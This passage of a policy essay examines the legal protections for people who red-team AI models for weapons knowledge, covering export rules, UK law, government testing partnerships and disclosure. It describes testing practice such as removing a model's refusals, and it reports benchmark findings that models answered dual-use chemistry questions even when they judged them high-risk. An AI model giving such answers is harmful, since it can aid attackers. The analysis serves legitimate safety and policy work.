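| Company promise | The model's developer | Lawsuits and account bans by that company | Export rules, criminal law, claims by anyone else |
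| Agency authorisation | BIS or the DDTC | Liability under that agency's rules, for the people and information covered | Other agencies' rules, weapons crimes, foreign law, account bans |
| Statutory defence | A legislature | Conviction for the offences listed | Offences not listed, export rules, account bans |

Testers therefore need different protections. An American who works alone, uses an ordinary account and shows the results only to the developer mostly needs the developer's promise. The leader of the fictional team already has the developer's permission but needs an agency's authorisation for her foreign colleagues. The British tester would benefit from a statutory defence to section 58, the UK offence of holding information useful to terrorists.

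Researchers have already sought an exemption for AI safety research from the US ban on bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended against it, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the ban.

### What the export agencies could authorise

In an October 2025 letter mostly about electricity, manufacturing and job training, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), also asked the White House for help with export law. He wants its science office to direct BIS and the DDTC to issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, or to confirm that companies do not need them. This would let companies work with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process.

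The two agencies would probably find it easier to authorise certain people to read a transcript than to confirm that the rules don't cover it. They could give an authorisation while still treating the transcript as controlled. If they instead said that a detailed answer about a listed pathogen is not controlled when a foreign tester reads it, they would have to explain why it is controlled when a foreign customer does.

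Neither agency could settle the nuclear part of the request by itself, because the Department of Energy has separate rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes and the Atomic Energy Act covers secret weapons design information.

Lehane does not say who would do the vetting or which nationalities would qualify. Bloomfield and colleagues, who are more specific, want BIS and the DDTC to issue guidance confirming that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security, to commit to making licensing decisions within a fixed time, and to state that testing needs no licence under the rule against supporting weapons work. The agencies could do most of this without changing any regulation.

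They also propose a narrow exemption, with a licence exception under the EAR and a matching one under the ITAR. Approved organisations could then work with foreign specialists without a separate licence for each case. The authors suggest four conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organisation has biosecurity protocols and screens its personnel.
- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
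- It undergoes periodic audits.

An official can check these conditions using a passport, a screening file and an access log. None of the conditions depends on what a tester intends, which may make the State Department more receptive to the proposal, since it said in 2016 that it had long wanted to avoid controls based on intent.

If "low-risk" countries were roughly the members of the Australia Group, the exemption would cover the fictional team's Canadian virologist and British tester, but not its chemist. Transcript C, on the military agent, would then need one permission instead of three. Transcript B, which would otherwise need between one and three, would also need only one.

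The condition on records conflicts with the advice of people worried about information hazards, who would rather delete a dangerous transcript once it has served its purpose. The agencies could reduce the conflict by accepting a log of who read each transcript, and when, instead of the full text.

### The comparison with child abuse images

Lehane's letter also asks the US Justice Department to grant immunity to "responsible AI companies" that test whether their models will produce sexual images of children. The conditions are stricter than those for weapons testing. Companies would work under strict containment, and the department's specialists or a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children would approve their protocols.

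Child-safety testers also face a more severe legal problem than most American weapons testers. An image that a model makes during a test may itself be illegal to create or possess, whereas a model's description of a pathogen is not a biological weapon. Their case for immunity is therefore stronger. British weapons testers are in a more similar position, because section 58 also makes it an offence to possess a record.

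The British government decided that child-safety testers needed a change in the law. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether AI could produce child sexual abuse material, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. In November 2025, members of the House of Lords heard the same argument, that testers who created illegal images during a test could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

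Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The power came into force on June 29, 2026, but it protects no one until ministers write the regulations, Parliament approves them, and the Secretary of State then authorises particular testers.

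The Act also makes it an offence to make or possess an AI model adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that the testing defence could allow approved organisations to hold these models to find out what they can do. The equivalent in weapons testing is a helpful-only model, or one retrained to be more dangerous, and the Act does not make it an offence to possess either.

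A person accused of the new offence can already defend herself by proving that she acted to prevent or investigate crime, but only after prosecutors have charged her. Authorisation would let her settle the matter before she started work, which is a large part of its value.

The British defence would not currently help a weapons tester, because none of the offences the Act lists concerns weapons or terrorism. The list does include one offence involving text, which is possessing a "paedophile manual" (an item that contains advice on abusing children). Parliament has therefore accepted that some people may need to hold forbidden instructions to make AI safer. Ministers can change the list by regulation, so in theory they could add section 58. However, the Home Office justified that power as a way to keep up with changes to the law on prohibited images, so Parliament would have good reason to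 object if ministers used it for weapons.

### Has the law stopped any tests?

The British government itself states in its memorandum that the law blocks one kind of testing. The evidence that export law also blocks testing AI models for weapons knowledge is weaker.

Lehane names no test that OpenAI delayed, narrowed or cancelled because of export licensing, and he asks for relief from many other rules. His letter is therefore better evidence that OpenAI dislikes the rules than that the rules have stopped any work.

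Bloomfield and colleagues describe a mismatch between licences that take a month or more and evaluations that take weeks. This partly reflects how quickly companies now choose to work. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 went through six months of evaluation before its release in 2023. A month's wait for a licence would have fitted easily into that period.

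There is better evidence that the legal risk is real than that it changes anyone's behaviour. The Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work, tested whether public models could generate information that the ITAR would probably control. It worked with an expert who had helped the DDTC decide which items the ITAR covers. According to Just Security, the results confirmed that the concern is not hypothetical. But some of the lawyers most worried about the rules evidently found a way to run such a test and then wrote about it. An all-American team could do this without a licence, so the example is weak evidence about international teams.

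Neither Lehane nor Bloomfield and colleagues cite a survey of testers or an enforcement case against one. The lack of cases may mean that the government has no interest in punishing safety tests. It may also mean that cautious companies keep foreign experts away from anything controlled, in which case the law is deterring work without producing any cases. Companies continue to hire testers from many countries, but outsiders can't tell how many of them have licences, how many never see controlled text, and how many work for companies that have not thought about the question.

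Better evidence would not be hard to collect. BIS keeps individual licence applications confidential, but it could publish how many were for AI safety testing and how long those took to process. Researchers could anonymously survey experts about whether they had turned down a particular job, and whether the reason was export law, fear of prosecution, low pay or something else. A company could find out what it loses by leaving foreigners out if it gave the same model to an all-American team and to a team of Americans and foreigners, then compared their findings. If Britain authorises child-safety testers, researchers could compare the number of tests before and after.

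For now, the evidence supports guidance more strongly than an exemption. Guidance is easy to issue and would help even if only a few experts are holding back. An exemption would loosen a control that may sometimes matter, so the agencies could reasonably ask companies to show first which tests they have had to forgo.

### What outsiders need to see

Legal protection would let more people test models, but it would not let others check their findings. Ee and colleagues write that outside evaluators need more from a developer than ordinary customer access, including the ability to train the model further and compare related versions of it. They also need expertise, time, money and computing power, and enough independence to choose their own methods. That independence should include some say over what they report and to whom. If the company controls all of this, an outside evaluation is hard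 to distinguish from an internal one.

Most people will never test the model and have only the company's report. STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025 by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, sets out what such a report should contain. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, where a model answers a fixed set of questions. It asks companies to explain:

- which threat the test relates to, and what score would suggest that the model is or is not dangerous
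- how many questions there were, who wrote them and how graders marked the answers
- which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the most out of it
- how the scores varied between runs, and how human experts did on the same questions
- what they concluded, and what evidence would have changed their minds

A reader can learn most of this without seeing a dangerous answer. For instance, a company doesn't help attackers by saying whether it tested a helpful-only version of the model, and readers need to know that before they can trust a low score.

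The sensitive items are the example question that STREAM also asks for and the description of how testers got the model to perform at its best. A company can choose a harmless example. It can also say that it trained the model to stop refusing but leave out how, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Outsiders then know roughly what the company did, but they can't judge how well it did it.

STREAM does not cover all of expert red teaming, but the same approach works for it. For transcript B, the company could report that it used a helpful-only model and that two experts independently rated an answer 3 out of 4. It could also report how long the experts had spent by then and what the company changed as a result. It should not name the pathogen or say which step the model helped with, because either detail could create an attention hazard.

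STREAM is voluntary. The EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both call for some publication but let companies keep some information secret.

Under the EU code, companies send a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove from it anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public therefore sees much less than the AI Office does, and the code's rule on summaries does not require companies to tell readers what they left out.

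California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The exception for other laws presumably covers export-controlled text, so a company would not have to break federal law to comply with SB 53.

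A company that redacts something under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is more useful to outsiders than the EU rule, because a reader who knows that a company withheld test results on public safety grounds can ask an official to look at them, while a reader of a summary may not realise that anything is missing. But the company first decides what to redact, and it could hide embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret.

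An outside reviewer who sees the full version of a redacted report, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, can say whether the redacted material would change the conclusion without revealing it. This works only if readers trust the reviewer, so they would want to know who chose the reviewer, who paid for the review, and whether the reviewer was free to publish criticism.

A company can want legal protection for testers without wanting the open results that independent researchers also ask for. In his letter, Lehane asks for less disclosure in some respects. He proposes exempting technical data shared with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, from freedom of information requests. This would probably change little for trade secrets, since US law already lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. He also suggests exempting companies that work with CAISI from state laws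 on the safety of advanced models. Depending on how Congress wrote such a rule, it could free them from SB 53's publication duties.

### Could an exemption shelter careless or malicious work?

Critics can object that anyone can call themselves a safety researcher. A person who wants a weapon could claim the exemption, and a careless company could use it to share dangerous transcripts with less supervision.

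The proposals would not make a weapons project lawful. An exemption from export licensing would leave the weapons statutes in place, including the ban on giving someone information while knowing they plan a violent crime. The exemption that Bloomfield and colleagues propose also covers only approved organisations, so a stranger could not claim it.

An insider is a harder case because he may pass the screening. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had died before he could stand trial, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Screening had not kept him out, and export controls would not have done so either, since an American needs no licence to learn from other Americans.

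This last point somewhat favours the exemption. Export law today doesn't require screening for the American leader of the fictional team. An exemption that made approved organisations screen everyone who reads dangerous transcripts, including citizens, would be stricter about insiders than the present rules. But the agencies would have to write the condition to cover everyone. If it covered only foreign staff, the exemption would remove one check and add very little.

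Conditions could also address carelessness, which the weapons bans hardly cover. A company could lose its exemption if it failed to encrypt its transcripts, limit who opens them or report leaks. The British Act shows how a government might enforce such conditions. Its regulations can let the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to cover the cost of supervision, and fine testers who break their conditions. The UK government wanted the power to create criminal offences in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow the safety conditions. But a US company that employs only Americans would not need an export exemption, so it could ignore any conditions attached to one.

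How well legal protection for testers works depends largely on who approves them. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) discusses a California bill that would have protected developers certified by private bodies from lawsuits over harm their models cause. It warns that developers would look for the least demanding certifier, and recommends that CAISI set biosecurity standards and that a federal programme accredit the evaluators. The same risk applies to any exemption for testers. Lehane's proposal for child-safety testing would accept protocols cleared by "similarly reputable entities", which leaves a company some room to choose a lenient one.

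Strict approval disadvantages the people this view most wants to help. A large developer can afford audits, fees and a compliance officer, but a university group or a lone researcher may not be able to. An approval system could easily end up protecting the companies' own teams and paid contractors, while the outsiders most likely to embarrass a company still work without legal protection.

Companies and governments could avoid some of this by requiring less of people whose work is less dangerous. A researcher who uses harmless proxy tasks, stops when she gets past a safeguard and reports the flaw privately does not need to collect a dangerous transcript. A company's promise not to sue or ban her would remove most of her legal risk. The audits and screening could then apply only to the far fewer people who need to read something like transcript B.

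## The view that governments should run or host the testing

Governments already control who may read dangerous documents by vetting people, clearing them to a certain level and prosecuting those who leak. Some people propose using that system for weapons red teaming, with officials running the most sensitive tests themselves or at least supplying the secure room and the rules. They often add that a company gets "legal cover" by working with a government, but that phrase can refer to at least seven different protections, and current partnerships provide only some of them.

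### What governments can add

The best argument for government testing is that intelligence agencies may know more about attackers than AI companies do. To find out whether its model would help a real attacker, a company has to guess who the attackers are and where they get stuck. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group tried to build a weapon and failed, and why. A model's help with whatever stopped that group matters more than its help with everything else. The agency can't publish what it knows, and few of the company's staff have the clearance to hear it in private.

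Governments can also test more than one company's models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Officials who have tested several developers' models can notice a shared weakness and warn each developer without showing it the others' transcripts.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI lead the testing of biological design tools (AI models that design things like proteins and DNA sequences), including non-commercial ones. A university group that builds such a tool probably has no red team or secure room. If testers have to check a transcript in a laboratory, a defence laboratory may already have the registration, containment and vetted staff that an AI company would take years to acquire.

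Governments may be short of computing power, though. Lehane wanted CAISI to become the hub for red teaming and for combining the results with intelligence, but he also told the White House that the government's classified computing systems had too few advanced chips. He proposed that private companies help to build classified data centres. OpenAI presumably wants to be one of those companies, but the shortage is plausible, and it would matter because a secure facility is of little use for testing a large model that its computers can't run.

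### How CAISI and UK AISI test

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By late October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no power to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

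Under these agreements, officials can test a model before and after its release. Edwards reports that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Some testing can happen in classified settings.

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it can't compel companies to cooperate. OpenAI says that when the institute tested its biological safeguards in 2025, it provided helpful-only models, let the testers switch off particular safeguards, and showed them the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

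The testers and the developer see the most of a test's results. Other agencies may see them if they help with the test. The public usually gets a summary, if anything. In May 2024 UK AISI published results for five models on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. It identified the models only by colours such as Red and Purple, so readers learned that some had expert-level knowledge but not which ones. Later that year, CAISI and UK AISI published joint reports that named the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and covered biology.

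In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. It would apparently keep testing models for other agencies, according to Gizmodo's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

A partnership with government can still produce a public test. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale developed it under a research agreement with CAISI, and government experts advised on its scope and question types, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). The roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models that recognised a question as dual-use usually answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

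Scale published these findings but withheld the questions, partly to stop future models from learning the answers. The government contributed what its experts knew, and nobody had to classify the results. However, the method works better for ordinary-looking questions than for expert red teaming. It can't show what a determined chemist would get out of a model in two days.

### Why nuclear secrets are different

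The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in a top secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was a first for an advanced AI model.

The Atomic Energy Act gave the company a strong reason to want the agency's help. The Act defines *Restricted Data* as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. This information is secret from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret". The government reads the Act as covering even a weapon design that a private person works out alone from library books.

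Secrecy laws make it very hard for a company to run nuclear red teaming by itself. Suppose a model writes what looks like part of a weapon design, and the company wants to know whether it is correct. The people who know have security clearances, and their assessment would itself be secret, so they could commit a crime by sharing it with someone who doesn't have a clearance.

NNSA and Anthropic found a way round this difficulty. The agency did the secret testing, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, written so that engineers without clearances could use it. Anthropic turned the list into an automatic filter. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, on several hundred invented prompts, the filter caught about 95% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations are probably harder to sort. Still,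 a government could use the same approach in biology, giving a company a list of warning signs without revealing the secret reasons for them.

US law has no equivalent of nuclear Restricted Data for biology or chemistry. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, nearly all American knowledge of atomic weapons came from one secret government project. Knowledge of pathogens and poisons has always been spread among hospitals, universities, farms and factories in every country, and vaccine makers need much of what an attacker would want. The nearest law is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order private inventors to keep an invention secret, but only if they have applied for a patent.

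Congress could extend the "born secret" rule to dangerous biology. Transcript B might then become an official secret as soon as the model wrote it, and the company could not legally keep it on its ordinary computers. Private red teaming would more or less end, and governments would have to do all the testing.

A court might also strike down such a law. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the government can treat such work as born secret.

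### What "legal cover" consists of

The table lists the different protections that people mean by "legal cover." The full terms of most testing agreements are not public, so the middle column is based on published descriptions and general law.

| Part of legal cover | What partnerships appear to provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Permission to test, access to restricted versions, confidentiality | Claims by anyone outside the agreement |
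| Authority to receive controlled information | Clearances for secrets; US officials in the United States need no export licence | The company's foreign experts |
| Government-purpose licence exceptions | A possible route for sending transcripts to UK AISI | Readers who do not work for a government |
| Classification | Protection for the government's own findings | Weapons crimes and export rules still apply, and leaks become more serious |
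| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Protection for trade secrets, classified findings and some joint research | Unclassified transcripts that officials produce themselves |
| Evidence of lawful purpose | A written record, made before the test, of who asked for it and why | Anything outside the assignment |
| Formal immunity | None in any published terms | Federal and state prosecutors, and other countries |

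OpenAI had been CAISI's partner for more than a year when Lehane wrote his letter in 2025, yet he still asked for export authorisations, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and protection from liability. This suggests that their agreement had not already provided them.

#### Licences

Working with a government partner removes some export problems. If an American official reads transcript C in Washington, nobody has exported anything. Sending the same transcript to London is harder, but both sets of US export rules contain provisions for some transfers that a US agency makes or directs. It might therefore be easier for CAISI to send the transcript to UK AISI than for the company to do so.

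These provisions do little for the company's own team. The Canadian virologist in San Francisco is not a government official, even if her employer has signed an agreement with the government. If CAISI sends its findings back to the company, she may need a licence to read them, just as she would if the company had run the test.

#### Classification

When officials run a test, they change the legal status of its results. Officials normally can't classify transcript B if the company draws it out of its own model, but they may be able to if CAISI staff draw it out, because the government has then produced it. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a combination of unclassified facts when the combination reveals something new that meets the usual standards for classification, and transcript B is that kind of combination.

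Classifying a transcript protects it from most thieves, but may also keep it from the engineers who need to fix the model. Classification is also poor legal cover, because it doesn't excuse anyone from a weapons statute and it adds offences for mishandling secrets. The leader of the fictional team could discuss a company transcript with an American colleague over lunch, but she might go to prison for discussing a classified one there.

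#### Freedom of information

US freedom-of-information law has no general exemption that lets the government withhold a document because it is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the Navy's use of an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold data about explosives stored at a base, although it left the Navy free to try other grounds.

The exemption for confidential business information fits a transcript that the company hands over, but it fits less well one that CAISI's staff made by prompting the model themselves. A research agreement like Scale's helps, because the law on such agreements lets an agency withhold certain results for up to five years, but a guide to a pathogen may be just as dangerous after that. The government could classify the guide, but that has the disadvantages already described, so Lehane's request for an exemption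 has a stronger basis here than for trade secrets.

#### Purpose and immunity

An agreement with a government is strong evidence of purpose. A prosecutor who wanted to show that the team meant to build a weapon would have to explain why it told the government first. The British tester has a procedural protection as well as her excuse under section 58. English prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions before they charge anyone under that section, and the director would probably refuse consent to charge a government tester.

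Evidence of purpose does not bind a prosecutor. American courts sometimes excuse people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal, but the official generally needs some responsibility for the law in question. A NIST scientist has no responsibility for the weapons statutes. A federal prosecutor can promise in writing not to bring charges, but depending on the wording, that promise may bind only the office that gave it. It does not bind the United Kingdom, Canada or state prosecutors, and California has its own criminal laws on weapons of mass destruction.

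The best-known recent example of officially approved testing involved DNA suppliers, which screen orders for dangerous sequences. In a study released in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of a past pandemic virus from 38 suppliers to test this screening, and 36 sent them. The FBI reportedly approved the test beforehand.

If the FBI approved the work in advance, the researchers had very good evidence of their purpose. But the FBI investigates crimes and does not decide whether to prosecute them, so its approval would not have given them immunity. They may not have needed immunity anyway, since possessing separate pieces of a virus is legally different from possessing the virus. An AI red team could take the same precaution by telling the FBI about a test in advance. It should get the reply and the agreed limits in writing, because a phone call would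 be hard to prove years later.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that brought the government closer to routinely testing advanced models, although only for hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

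The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft had a 90-day review. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who welcomed the shorter period because companies could fit it alongside their other pre-release work. He also said the framework should apply only to models that are a real advance in hacking ability. A biological test of the same model might need different experts and a different secure room, so a company that wants to release the model quickly may not welcome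 a second review.

The order gives testers very little protection. It requires suitable confidentiality, security and protection against insiders, which would be useful for biological testing too. But it contains no export authorisation or immunity. Its last section says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company couldn't use it to hold an agency to a promise.

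Officials finalised the framework by early August. News reports at the time, including *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), said it was for testing hacking. Officials kept the text secret, so it is difficult to establish whether they also added biology or chemistry. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not indicated when it might publish the text. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

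Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They agreed to monitor their models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also agreed to have outside auditors and a board committee check their controls. These commitments cover the companies' own work and don't make the government responsible for biological testing. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

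At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who reads dangerous transcripts to check those controls will be subject to the same export rules as any other reader.

### Who checks a secret test

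Critics say that government testing could replace one set of private claims with another. If a company gives its model to an agency that classifies the results, the public has to trust the agency as well as the company, and neither may be free to explain itself. CBS News points out that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of reviews under the June framework, or even say whether a review took place. The public knows about OpenAI's submission of its Astra model mainly because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, chose to mention it.

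Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying a benchmark stops adversaries from learning what the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

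Members of both parties have raised concerns about secrecy. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that it helps American developers compete (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to the Commerce Department in August about reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and blocked its assessments. He also cited reports that CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements.

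Supporters can reply that an agency could keep its methods and transcripts secret while still publishing the model's name, the date of the test, the general subject and whether the model crossed a threshold. The 2024 joint reports included at least this much. The order on classification also forbids officials from classifying information merely to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. That rule is hard for outsiders to enforce, though, because they cannot easily argue that a document is merely embarrassing if they haven't seen it.

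The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. This would make the tests more technically credible but would do less for public accountability, because the centres depend on the Defense Department for funding and would still do much of the work in secret.

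### Foreign experts

Security clearances generally go to citizens, so a US government test could easily exclude both the Canadian virologist and the chemist. An export licence might let the virologist read transcript C at the company, but it would not get her into a classified test. Moving the test to the government would therefore solve one legal problem by removing some of the best testers. If the virologist is the only team member who would spot a subtle mistake in the model's answer, the test may be less accurate without her, even if it is more secure.

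Sharing between governments can help some foreign testers get access to restricted material. The United States and Britain have exchanged classified information for decades, so a cleared tester at UK AISI may be able to read a transcript that her Canadian counterpart in San Francisco can't. Allied institutes can also run their own tests. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). More institutes would bring in more foreign experts, but transcripts could also leak from each one.

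The United States might prevent its allies from testing early. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June order as giving the US government an exclusive preview, ahead of any other trusted partner. According to Conner, it is an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI might get a model too late to influence its release. If it does not, a company could let the US and UK governments test at the same time, which would be much better for catching mistakes.

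### Political favour

A company that depends on a government for permission, intelligence and a secure room has a lot to lose by annoying it, and good relations with one part of the government don't guarantee good relations with another. Anthropic had spent two years helping the Energy Department's nuclear agency test the company's models when the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and Anthropic sued.

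The Commerce Department's June letters restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models made the concern more pressing. Just Security reports that some observers suspected the government had singled the company out because of the earlier dispute, though their suspicion does not prove a motive. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use the new order against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test when the government can restrict its models by letter.

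Supporters can fairly answer that companies have their own biases. A developer may want to release a product on time, and its testers may want to keep their jobs. Political influence on a government tester is a reason to make the tester more independent, not necessarily to leave testing to developers. The Tony Blair Institute wants UK AISI to become an independent body at arm's length from ministers, with technical duties and no regulatory powers, so that companies continue to trust it. Without such powers, however, it couldn't force a reluctant company to hand over a model.

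American supporters of government testing have a harder case to make because the White House can reportedly remove CAISI's leaders and stop its publications. Published criteria and fixed terms for those leaders would help. A company could also protect itself by working with two governments, so that a dispute with one would not end all outside testing.

### What other governments may suspect

When an intelligence agency draws weapons knowledge out of a model in a classified room, it can look as if the state is studying how to make weapons, even though the same work at a private company would look like product testing. The secret US projects that *The New York Times* revealed in 2001 raised this suspicion, and secrecy made them look worse.

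The Department of Homeland Security planned a biodefence centre whose staff would study how attackers might obtain, modify and use pathogens. In 2004 Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned that such work could look like weapons development and might become it. Leonard had led the US delegation that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

An AI test that produces only text creates less suspicion than a programme that grows pathogens. But the text could also help a state that later decided to build a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could check what happened to it. If several governments test secretly, each may conclude that the others are collecting methods and decide that it needs to do the same.

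Governments can reduce that suspicion without publishing transcripts. Members of the convention already exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes, and they could add which agency tests AI models, roughly how many people take part and what rules stop them from moving to laboratory work. Joint tests would reassure allies somewhat more, because officials from another country would see the work. Neither step would convince a government that assumes the declarations are false. For that reason, a civilian body such as NIST is probably a better host than an intelligence agency. The intelligence agency could share its knowledge of threats without doing the testing.

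### What the fictional team should hand over

The leader can divide the testing between her team and CAISI. Her team can keep the textbook questions and harmless proxy tasks, where the virologist and the chemist are most useful and the legal problems are smallest. If an official needs to know whether the model helps with a military agent, CAISI can run that test with cleared staff, so that Transcript C never has to be on the company's servers.

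Before signing an agreement, the company should ask who will own the transcripts, whether its engineers will learn enough to fix what the testers find, and whether CAISI may share the results with the British government. It should also ask which agency has approved any export, since CAISI can't waive the State Department's rules. If officials know about the test and don't object, but no agency has approved the export, the company has a helpful record of its purpose but still needs a licence.

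## Is a model's answer already public, or new controlled information?

Whether the fictional team needs a licence, and how much a thief would gain from its files, depend partly on whether the model wrote anything new. If the model only repeats what anyone can read in a library, neither set of US export rules covers its answers, and stealing them saves a thief little more than the time needed to look the information up. If it writes something that no public source contains, the company may need a licence to show it to the chemist, and the transcript may be the only copy of a dangerous idea.

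To judge whether a model's answer reveals anything new, a lawyer would look for the same information in public sources, while a biologist would ask whether the transcript would let someone do more than they could with a search engine. They can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

### The two published exclusions

The EAR's exclusion is broader. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include technology available through libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. A manuscript counts as published once its author submits it to a journal for publication.

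Under the ITAR's equivalent, *§ 120.34 Public domain* in the Code of Federal Regulations, information is in the public domain only if it is published and generally available through one of eight channels. These include bookstores, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and releases that a government department has approved, but not the internet. In 2019 a federal judge in New York ruled that the list is complete. She thought an online library could count as a library, but the internet as a whole could not.

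Models learn a lot from ordinary websites, and Just Security notes that some training data may meet the EAR's standard for public information but not the ITAR's. A model that copied a blog post about a military agent word for word could therefore produce text that is free to share under the EAR but controlled under the ITAR.

Both sets of rules also exclude fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, the ITAR limit this exclusion to accredited universities in the United States, but the EAR do not. An AI company could therefore use the EAR exclusion in principle.

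| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Available to the public without limits on passing it on | Published and generally available through one of eight channels |
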